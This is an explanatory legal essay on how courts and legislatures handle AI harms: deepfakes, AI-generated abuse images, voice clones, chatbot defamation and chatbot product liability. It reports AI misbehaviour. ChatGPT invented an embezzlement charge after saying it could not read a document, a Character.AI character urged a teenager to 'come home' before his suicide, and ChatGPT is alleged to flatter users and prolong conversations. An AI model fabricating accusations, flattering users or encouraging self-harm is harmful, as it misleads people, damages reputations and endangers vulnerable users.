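Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 defines an intimate image as one that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person undressed, or in certain other intimate situations, where an ordinary person would expect privacy. The words "appears to depict" cover fakes however they were made, so Australia did not need a separate term for deepfakes.

In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, Justice Longbottom (2025) applied that definition to Anthony Rotondo, who had posted 12 deepfakes of six Australians between November 2022 and May 2023. Rotondo found pictures of them online, uploaded these to a webpage that produced nude or semi-nude versions, and posted the results on a deepfake site. This was the first civil penalty case under the Act. Rotondo admitted liability and had no lawyer, so nobody contested the meaning of "intimate image", but the judge still checked independently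 that the agreed facts met the definition.

Enforcement was much harder. When the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent Rotondo a removal notice on May 5, 2023, he replied that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". The law did cover him, because it applies if either the person who posts the image or the person in it ordinarily lives in Australia. But the regulator could do little while he was abroad, and he posted six more images, some in retaliation against people involved in the notice. He came to Australia on holiday that October, and police arrested him on other matters. He did not hand over his account details so that officials could remove the pictures until November, almost a year after he had posted the first.

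The court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The penalties were A$15,000 to A$18,500 for each image he posted before the notice, A$35,000 for each one he posted after it, and A$40,000 for ignoring the notice and a related direction. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* says the regulator had sought a significant penalty to reflect how serious the breaches were.

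Britain adopted similar wording much earlier. In 1994, when the worry was photo-editing software, Parliament extended the offences on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", meaning any image, made by computer graphics or in any other way, that "appears to be a photograph". Because the definition depends on how the image looks, it also covers the output of image generators that did not exist for another quarter of a century.

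Parliament did not do the same for adults. When it made revenge porn a crime in England and Wales in 2015, it expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. It chose to do this even though it had known for two decades how to write a broader definition. In 2023 it replaced the offence with one that covers images which show "or appear to show" a person in an intimate state.

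### Child abuse images that show no real child

The US Congress tried the British approach to child abuse images, but the Supreme Court struck it down under the First Amendment, which protects speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court had held that people may keep obscene material at home, even though the government can ban its sale. Obscenity is a narrow class of sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for sexual images of real children, allowing states to punish possession at home because the trade in such images harms the children. In 1996, Congress extended federal law to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court rejected that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because producing a virtual image abuses no child.

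Congress responded with a different statute, section 1466A of title 18, which it limited mostly to obscene images. The statute covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, and prosecutors need not show that the child exists. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Eddie Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction under that section for receiving a hand-drawn cartoon, which is a different offence from possessing one. The Eighth Circuit had rejected his constitutional argument in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children in them are real or fictional.

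The same section plainly covered the images in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing such images, and with sending some to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

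In *United States v. Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote for the Seventh Circuit, which on August 25 upheld the dismissal of the charge for possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The other charges remain. *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home, and the *Osborne* exception concerns images of real children. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government needed a reason to extend that exception to virtual children, but the Supreme Court had already rejected its reasons in 2002. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that the ruling was unanimous and applies to images that do not depict a particular child, so someone who fakes a sexual image of a real child cannot rely on it.

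Anderegg escaped the possession charge on constitutional grounds, not because of a gap in the law's definition. The definition already covered every image he was accused of keeping, so broader wording would not help prosecutors.

AI strengthens one of the arguments that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. The government argued that realistic fakes would make it hard to prove that an image showed a real child, so people with real abuse images could avoid conviction. The Court doubted this and held that the government may not ban lawful speech as a way to reach unlawful speech. Lee's opinion acknowledges that software can now produce images virtually indistinguishable from those of real children. According to Berkemeyer, in *You Can’t Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*, Lee also wrote separately, joined by Judge Kolar, about how AI has outpaced the precedents. Calvert (2026),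 in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Only that Court can overrule its own decisions, so a new statute from Congress would probably meet the same objection.

### Cloned voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to buyers who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI speech. Lehrman received $1,200 in 2020 after the buyer promised that the recordings were for internal research only. Sage received $400 in 2019 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard a podcast narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling clones of both actors' voices to its subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

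They sued, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. Both sides argued over which legal terms fit a voice clone, and Judge Oetken (2025) ruled on that question in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* without deciding what Lovo had done. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, called the ruling a useful map of such claims.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
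|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's messages had limited how it could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers rights it may not have had |
| Copyright: Sage's recording in a presentation | Survived | Lovo played part of the actual recording |
| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
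| Copyright: speech from the clones | Dismissed | Copyright allows imitation of recorded sounds |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices did not work as trademarks |
| Federal false advertising law | Dismissed | No relevant false statement and no resulting injury |
| Fraud | Dismissed | No loss of the right kind, and the claim repeated the contract claim |

The copyright claim over cloned speech failed because of how the Copyright Act defines the rights in a sound recording. The owner can stop others from copying the actual sounds in it, but not from making new recordings that merely "imitate or simulate" those sounds. A clone reading a new script produces a new recording. Oetken treated it like a musical cover or a human impression and held that better technology made no difference. The actors owned their recordings, but nobody can own a voice under copyright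 law. They later rewrote their claim about training, and Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked the court that September to dismiss it again.

Trademark law came closer to covering the case. Oetken rejected Lovo's arguments that a voice can never qualify and that only celebrities can sue. But a trademark has to identify where a product comes from, and these actors' voices were the product itself. He worried that a broader reading would let any performer sue a rival who happened to sound similar.

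New York's Civil Rights Law forbids anyone to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of living people, because it had added "digital replica" only to its law for dead people. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in Lindsay Lohan's suit against a video game company, that a computer-made figure can be a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to add replicas of living people. Lohan lost only because the character was not recognisably her.

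Oetken also relied on the principle that general words in a statute include later technology, and on the law's purpose of protecting a person's identity. Holmes had rejected similar reasoning in *McBoyle*, but that was a criminal case, and "voice" is a general word that doesn't appear in a list of narrower terms.

Oetken also had to apply the law's deadline flexibly. A claim normally expires one year after first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material more than a year before the lawsuit. But a new publication restarts the clock, and he thought the new speech that the software kept producing in the actors' voices could plausibly count as one.

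The two advertising claims had different outcomes because only the federal law lists what the false advertising must be about. Lovo told subscribers that they were buying full commercial rights to the voices. Federal law prohibits false advertising about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin", and Oetken held that a false claim to have a licence is not about any of these. New York's consumer law prohibits "deceptive acts or practices" in general, and the same promise was enough there because subscribers who used the clones without the actors' consent could be sued themselves.

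### Protecting a person's identity

New York's law helps people when someone uses their voice to sell things. It would probably not have covered Kramer's robocall, which was a political message. It also doesn't clearly apply to scams in which a caller clones a grandson's voice and asks for bail money.

The FTC's impersonation rule covers scammers who pose as governments or businesses, as StateScoop's *FTC finalizes rule protecting governments, businesses from AI impersonation scams* reported in February 2024. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank breaks the rule, but one who poses only as the victim's grandson does not. The grandson scam is still fraud, and the FTC can still treat it as a deceptive practice, but the agency can't use the rule to go directly to federal court to make the scammer return the money.

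On the day it finalised the rule, the FTC proposed to extend it to the impersonation of individuals, citing the threat from AI deepfakes. It also asked whether the rule should cover firms, such as AI platforms, that know or have reason to know scammers are using their services for impersonation. The proposal has stalled. As with the campaign statute, the gap comes from which people the rule covers, not from AI.

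Tennessee's older law protected a person's name, photograph and likeness but did not mention voice. The ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice and defined it to include both a person's actual voice and a simulation of it, so a court there can apply the law to a voice clone without relying on Oetken's reasoning. The Act also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission.

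The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as a new form of intellectual property that would let every individual control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People and companies that produce or distribute a replica without permission would be liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), but committee approval does not make it law.

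Some senators who let the bill through had doubts about it. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and that Alex Padilla commented on the duties it would place on platforms. New York avoids part of the free speech problem by limiting its law to advertising and trade and exempting newsworthy uses. A broader federal right would help more victims, but courts would have to decide how it applies to parody, documentaries and political speech.

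## Defamation: who publishes a statement that no human wrote

A chatbot can harm someone with text alone, for instance by answering a question about a lawsuit with an invented accusation of theft. Developers call such inventions hallucinations. The language models behind chatbots write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so an answer can be fluent and specific without having a source. Defamation law has dealt with false accusations for centuries, but judges developed it for statements that a person had written or spoken.

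### The elements applied to a chatbot

The details vary by state, but an American claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about himself, publication, fault and harm.

A chatbot's answer that a named man embezzled money looks like a statement of fact, because it is either true or false. The claimant must also show that a reasonable reader would take the answer as a claim about the real world. Chatbot companies argue that a reasonable reader would not, because they warn users that answers may be wrong.

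Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. An answer on a single user's screen can be enough, though a man who only asks a chatbot about himself has no case. Who communicates the statement is less obvious. The company builds and runs the software, but no employee chooses the words or sees them before the user does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, once argued that ChatGPT's output is not publication, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. If a court agreed, defamation law would not cover the harm that output causes.

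A private claimant usually has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court derived the actual malice rule from the First Amendment in 1964 to leave room for honest mistakes in public debate.

Chatbots can cause harm such as lost business, damage to reputation and distress, but different users may get different answers to the same question, and a claimant usually cannot see what other people received.

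### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose board he sat on, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got accurate summaries. He then entered a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation accused Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a spokesman for the foundation, had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

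When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation filed the complaint, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

When Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that ChatGPT's output was not publication. The Gwinnett County Superior Court refused without giving reasons in its January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

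First, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's output could be made up, and he had seen both OpenAI's warnings and a reply from ChatGPT stating that it could not read the document. Walters had argued that disclaimers should not be enough. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it.

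Second, Walters could not prove fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he offered none. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make mistakes. Cason answered that this would make the company liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not rebut him.

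Third, Walters conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reported.

Cason did not decide whether OpenAI was a publisher. When she discussed negligence, she assumed that it was, asking what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done. Walters lost because other elements of his claim failed, so his case is not an example of a category gap.

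The first ground comes closest to putting a whole kind of text outside defamation law, which would happen if no chatbot answer could ever count as a statement of fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits like this are pointless. But Cason relied on what this reader knew and had just read. Someone who looks up a builder before hiring him and sees only a confident paragraph is in a different position. Even on the broadest reading of the first ground, Walters would still have lost on the other two.

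### Whose state of mind counts

Even if OpenAI is a publisher, it arguably escapes liability under the fault rules in much the same way. Cason held that Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough. The output did not exist until Riehl asked for it, and nobody at OpenAI read it before he did. On this reasoning, a public figure can hardly ever prove actual malice the first time a chatbot invents something about him.

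A newspaper would be in a worse position because a reporter who makes up an embezzlement charge knows it is false, and the paper that employs him can be liable based on what he knew. Courts therefore accept evidence that someone fabricated a story as evidence of actual malice. When software fabricates the story, the claimant has no reporter whose knowledge they can point to. AI creates this difficulty, unlike the gap in the federal campaign statute, which would be the same for a forged letter.

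The problem is limited, though, because private people do not need to prove what anyone knew. They can show negligence with evidence about testing, filters and what competitors do, none of which Walters produced. They may still find it hard to win against a market leader, since, as Eric Goldman's blog observes, OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard. Public figures face the same barrier when a human makes an honest mistake. If a newspaper prints a false charge because a convincing forgery fooled its reporter, it will usually avoid liability too, as the Supreme Court intended.

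For these reasons, the fault rules are better treated as a separate obstacle than as a category gap. A statute declaring that AI companies are publishers would not have helped Walters. He needed a different fault rule, and a legislature cannot enact one for public figures because the Constitution requires actual malice.

The difficulty also shrinks once someone complains. After that, people at the company may know exactly which false statements their software is producing.

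### Complaints before the output: Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has based his case against Google largely on complaints he made to the company. In December 2023 he learned that Google's chatbot, Bard, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini that month. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

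He is suing over 22 outputs from August 14 to October 17, 2025, all after those letters. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

On July 24, Judge Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. At this stage, Delaware judges assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, which is an easier test than the federal one.

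Google challenged publication, objecting that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about things they had read, and cited output from Google's own chatbot stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to rely on software that, by his own account, constantly makes things up. Adams thought it at least possible that the figure was right, which was sufficient at that stage.

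By the same reasoning, Starbuck's claim survived Google's challenge on actual malice. A claimant suing an organisation must eventually prove that the particular people responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind. Google argued that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers who could act on them. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers could be excluded from those responsible, since managing such a product is a team effort and there is little case law on how the rule applies to AI. She thought it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and that the right people had read them and done nothing. She also gave some weight to an alleged admission in the chatbot's output that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like Starbuck.

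On damages, Google said that Tennessee law applied and required proof of actual harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of his distress, including his fear that someone would attack his family, was enough under either state's law.

Google relied on *Walters* throughout, but Cason had decided that case after seeing the evidence. Adams had no evidence before her, including Google's disclaimers, so she could not tell which users had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require the recipient to have believed the statement.

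The next stage will be much harder for Starbuck, because he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The chatbot's two "admissions" are probably very weak evidence. A chatbot generates descriptions of its own design and audience the same way it generates any other answer, and nothing in the case so far suggests that this one had access to the relevant records. The letters are better evidence, but Adams had not seen them. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require this of him yet, but the answer may matter at trial.

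The ruling does not settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for this motion that it could. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta over its chatbot but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Lost contracts: Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a case without most of the weaknesses in Walters's. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in state court on March 11, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over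 false AI generated claims*, which also reports at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over the previous two years.

If the allegations are right, these readers believed what they read and took their business elsewhere, so the company can point to both a statement taken as fact and a loss. It may also have to prove only negligence, if the court does not treat it as a public figure. That would make the case a better test than *Walters* of whether ordinary defamation law can handle a hallucination. The court does not appear to have ruled on liability yet.

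### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than the courts in any of these American cases. On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows with its search results.

In January, someone had searched for the publishers' trading name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It connected the publishers with "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions, and with other firms to which they had no link. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

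The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address, so the publishers used its online form. A similar overview was still appearing on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes direct interferers, who violate someone's rights through their own conduct, from indirect interferers, who knowingly contribute to a violation by somebody else. Search engines have usually counted as indirect interferers. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, they have to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. The question in Munich was therefore whether the overviews were Google's own content or other people's content that Google merely helped users find.

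The court held that they were Google's own, for three reasons:

- **Wording and structure.** The overviews did not just list links. They answered the question with a "Yes", sorted the material under new headings and told readers what to do.
- **New claims.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms. The court gave this point the most weight.
- **Control.** Google had introduced the system and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

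Google relied on the 2018 decision and an earlier one about autocomplete, but the court distinguished both. The Federal Court had protected search engines because people could not find their way around the internet without them. Search links already meet that need, so an overview is convenient but not essential. A search engine also cannot easily investigate what strangers have written on their websites, whereas Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used. The autocomplete decision differed because an overview answers a question instead of suggesting one.

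The court also declined to extend the search engine rules to AI Overviews because doing so would leave some victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, anyone harmed by a falsehood that took some investigation to expose would have nobody to hold responsible. Like the American court that accepted a robot's "telepossession" of a shipwreck, the court considered the older rule's purpose before deciding whether to apply it.

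Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered with the press law principle that a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews were complete statements, with no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link behind it.

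The court treated the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. The accusation lost that protection mainly because it rested on the invented connection with other firms. The judges also reasoned, in the German text of LG München I (2026), that an opinion generated by an algorithm expresses no person's conviction, so Google's interest in free expression carried less weight. The absence of a human author therefore counted against Google, whereas OpenAI had benefited in the Georgia case from the fact that nobody at the company knew about the output.

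The publishers won only part of their case. They failed to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt collector, and another statement they complained of did not appear in either overview, as the online advertising news site PPC Land reports. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation.

Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final. Other German courts have been moving in a similar direction. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt decision that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle, and a Hamm ruling that may take the issue to the Federal Court of Justice. However, the law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with a second recent decision and finds that both courts considered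 whether the output was the provider's own statement but took different approaches.

### Stopping a statement or paying for it

Much of the difference between the German and American outcomes comes from what the claimants wanted, so the cases do not show that German law covers AI defamation and American law does not. The publishers asked for an injunction, an order to stop. German law does not require fault for such an order, as LG München I specifies, and the publishers did not have to prove any financial loss. Walters asked for money, so he had to prove fault and harm. Two of Cason's three grounds would therefore not have defeated a claim like the one in Munich. If the publishers sued Google for damages in Germany, they too would generally have to prove fault and a loss.

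The two courts disagreed about whether readers would take the text at face value, and the remedy does not explain why. The reason is partly factual, since Riehl had received repeated warnings and the Munich overviews contained none. It is also partly legal, because Cason focused on a reader in Riehl's position, while the Munich judges had in mind a casual reader who might never click a link.

Walters could not easily have copied the publishers' approach, either. American judges are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial, because the First Amendment makes such orders hard to justify. Some will prohibit a defendant from repeating a statement, but only after a final ruling that it is defamatory.

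A comparison with English law shows that *Walters* was also a weak case. In England, a claimant must show that a statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. According to the media law blog Inforrm, this would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. The blog considers the question of who publishes an AI-generated statement unresolved in England.

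### Information "provided by another"

An American claimant who can prove every element of defamation may still lose under Section 230. The immunity covers only information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. It therefore protects a chatbot company only if the chatbot's output comes from "another" provider.

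The companies can reasonably argue that some of a model's output comes from other people, because the model learns from text that others wrote and responds to a prompt that the user wrote. Courts have also protected automated editing. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered a Google search preview that ran the end of one court case into the name of the next, making a man appear to have been involved in a child indecency case. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else's website and Google had only shortened and displayed them.

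The argument against protection relies on the phrase "in whole or in part". Another appeals court held in 2008 that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. No website had made the embezzlement charge that ChatGPT invented, and Riehl had not suggested it, so it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it should not cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court decided that case without interpreting the statute.

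The answer may well depend on the output. A chatbot that quotes a defamatory review word for word acts much like a search engine. If a user types in a false rumour and asks for a more polished version, the rumour came from the user. The company's position is weakest when the software adds an accusation found in neither its sources nor the prompt. The Munich overviews would be hard to classify because Google said some of the complaints came from customer reviews, but the link to the other firms was new.

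Neither *Walters* in 2025 nor *Starbuck* in 2026 resolved the Section 230 question. Cason did not include the statute among her three grounds, and Google did not include it among the three arguments in its motion to dismiss. By leaving it out, Google did not concede that the statute is irrelevant. Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot as a defective product hope to avoid Section 230, because they are not asking a court to treat the company as a publisher or speaker.

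Section 230 immunity covers only information "provided by another", so a victim would benefit if generated text did not fit that category. The company would lose its immunity, and the case would proceed on the ordinary elements of defamation. If courts decide instead that all such text comes from somebody else, the victim of a hallucination would have no other author to sue, which is the problem that worried the Munich judges.

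## Product liability: is a chatbot a product?

Several American families claim that a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. Many of them have sued the developer as the maker of a defective product, partly to avoid Section 230. If a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, their product liability claims fail, however dangerous the chatbot's design was.

### What depends on the word

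In Europe and most of the United States, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If a lemonade bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler pays even if it inspected every bottle. The usual justification is that a manufacturer can prevent accidents better than a buyer can, or can spread their cost across its customers.

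Someone harmed by a service, such as a surveyor's report, or by following an idea usually has to prove negligence.

The difference is smaller when a claimant objects to a whole design rather than one faulty item, as most chatbot claims do. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the designers were careless. Product status still helps the claimant, because she does not have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, and she can sue other companies that supplied or distributed the product.

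### Books, charts and newspapers

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and a federal appeals court ruled against them. The harm came from the book's ideas rather than its paper or binding, and the court did not treat those ideas as a product. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. The victims could not recover for negligence either, because a publisher generally has no duty to check that its books are accurate.

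The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products. It reasoned that a chart is a tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use one. The court said software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

The European Union's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

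For a long time, courts rarely had to decide whether software was a product. Faulty programs mostly caused purely financial losses, which product liability law generally does not compensate. Chatbots make the question harder to avoid because some claimants blame the words a chatbot produced for a death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, and at the time it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He spoke mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024, he told the character that he could "come home" right away, and it urged him to do so. He died by suicide moments later.

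His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the technology. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service. They also argued that its output was speech, which users had a First Amendment right to receive.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected both arguments at a stage when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Florida's courts follow a standard statement of product liability law that gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition. They decide new cases by considering the purpose of strict liability and what other courts have done.

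Other courts had generally refused to treat ideas, images or words as products. They had dismissed product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, and over the *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had allowed a product liability claim by a person hit by a Lyft driver, who was allegedly distracted by the company's app. The alleged defect was in how the app worked, not in any idea it expressed.

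Conway applied this distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some allegations were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

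Commentators disagree about how much this decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents it as part of a broader change. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI systems the focus on function and design that they developed for social media. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reads it more narrowly, with the app counting as a product only where the defect lies in its design.

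The order supports the narrower account. Conway rejected the argument that such an app can never be a product, but she limited her holding to particular claims. She was also a federal trial judge interpreting Florida law, so no other court has to follow her.

Conway also reasoned in the order that even if conversations with the characters were what ultimately harmed Sewell, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is harder to limit, because it could apply to nearly everything a chatbot writes. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is safe. Under *Winter*, the answer looks like an idea, which Conway's holding excludes. But the developer's choices about training and testing made the answer possible, so a claimant could describe the same mistake as a design defect. The order does not settle which description a court should accept.

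The judge's treatment of the First Amendment adds to the uncertainty. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. If the output expresses nothing, it is unclear what the excluded "ideas or expressions" in the app would be. Treating it as speech would make the exclusion matter more and also give the company a constitutional defence. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free speech group, calls her analysis cursory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

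Much of Garcia's case could have continued even if the app had been a service rather than a product. Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, which her negligence claim required, and that Google could be liable for aiding and abetting.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement meant that no appeals court reviewed the holding.

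### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

California's courts may have to answer the same question about ChatGPT. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on February 3 that twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from around the state proceed together. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the lawsuits. Two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams.

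The February order did not change products liability law, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts in its subtitle that the litigation will "rewrite AI laws in products liability". The order paused the cases and barred further arguments about whether the complaints were legally adequate until a judge was assigned to run them. The court's title for the proceedings does not show that ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination had called them the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation".

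Their petition seems designed to fall on the right side of Conway's line. It alleges that ChatGPT's features make it dangerous: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations, and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). It also alleges that OpenAI tested the software too little and failed to warn people about the risks.

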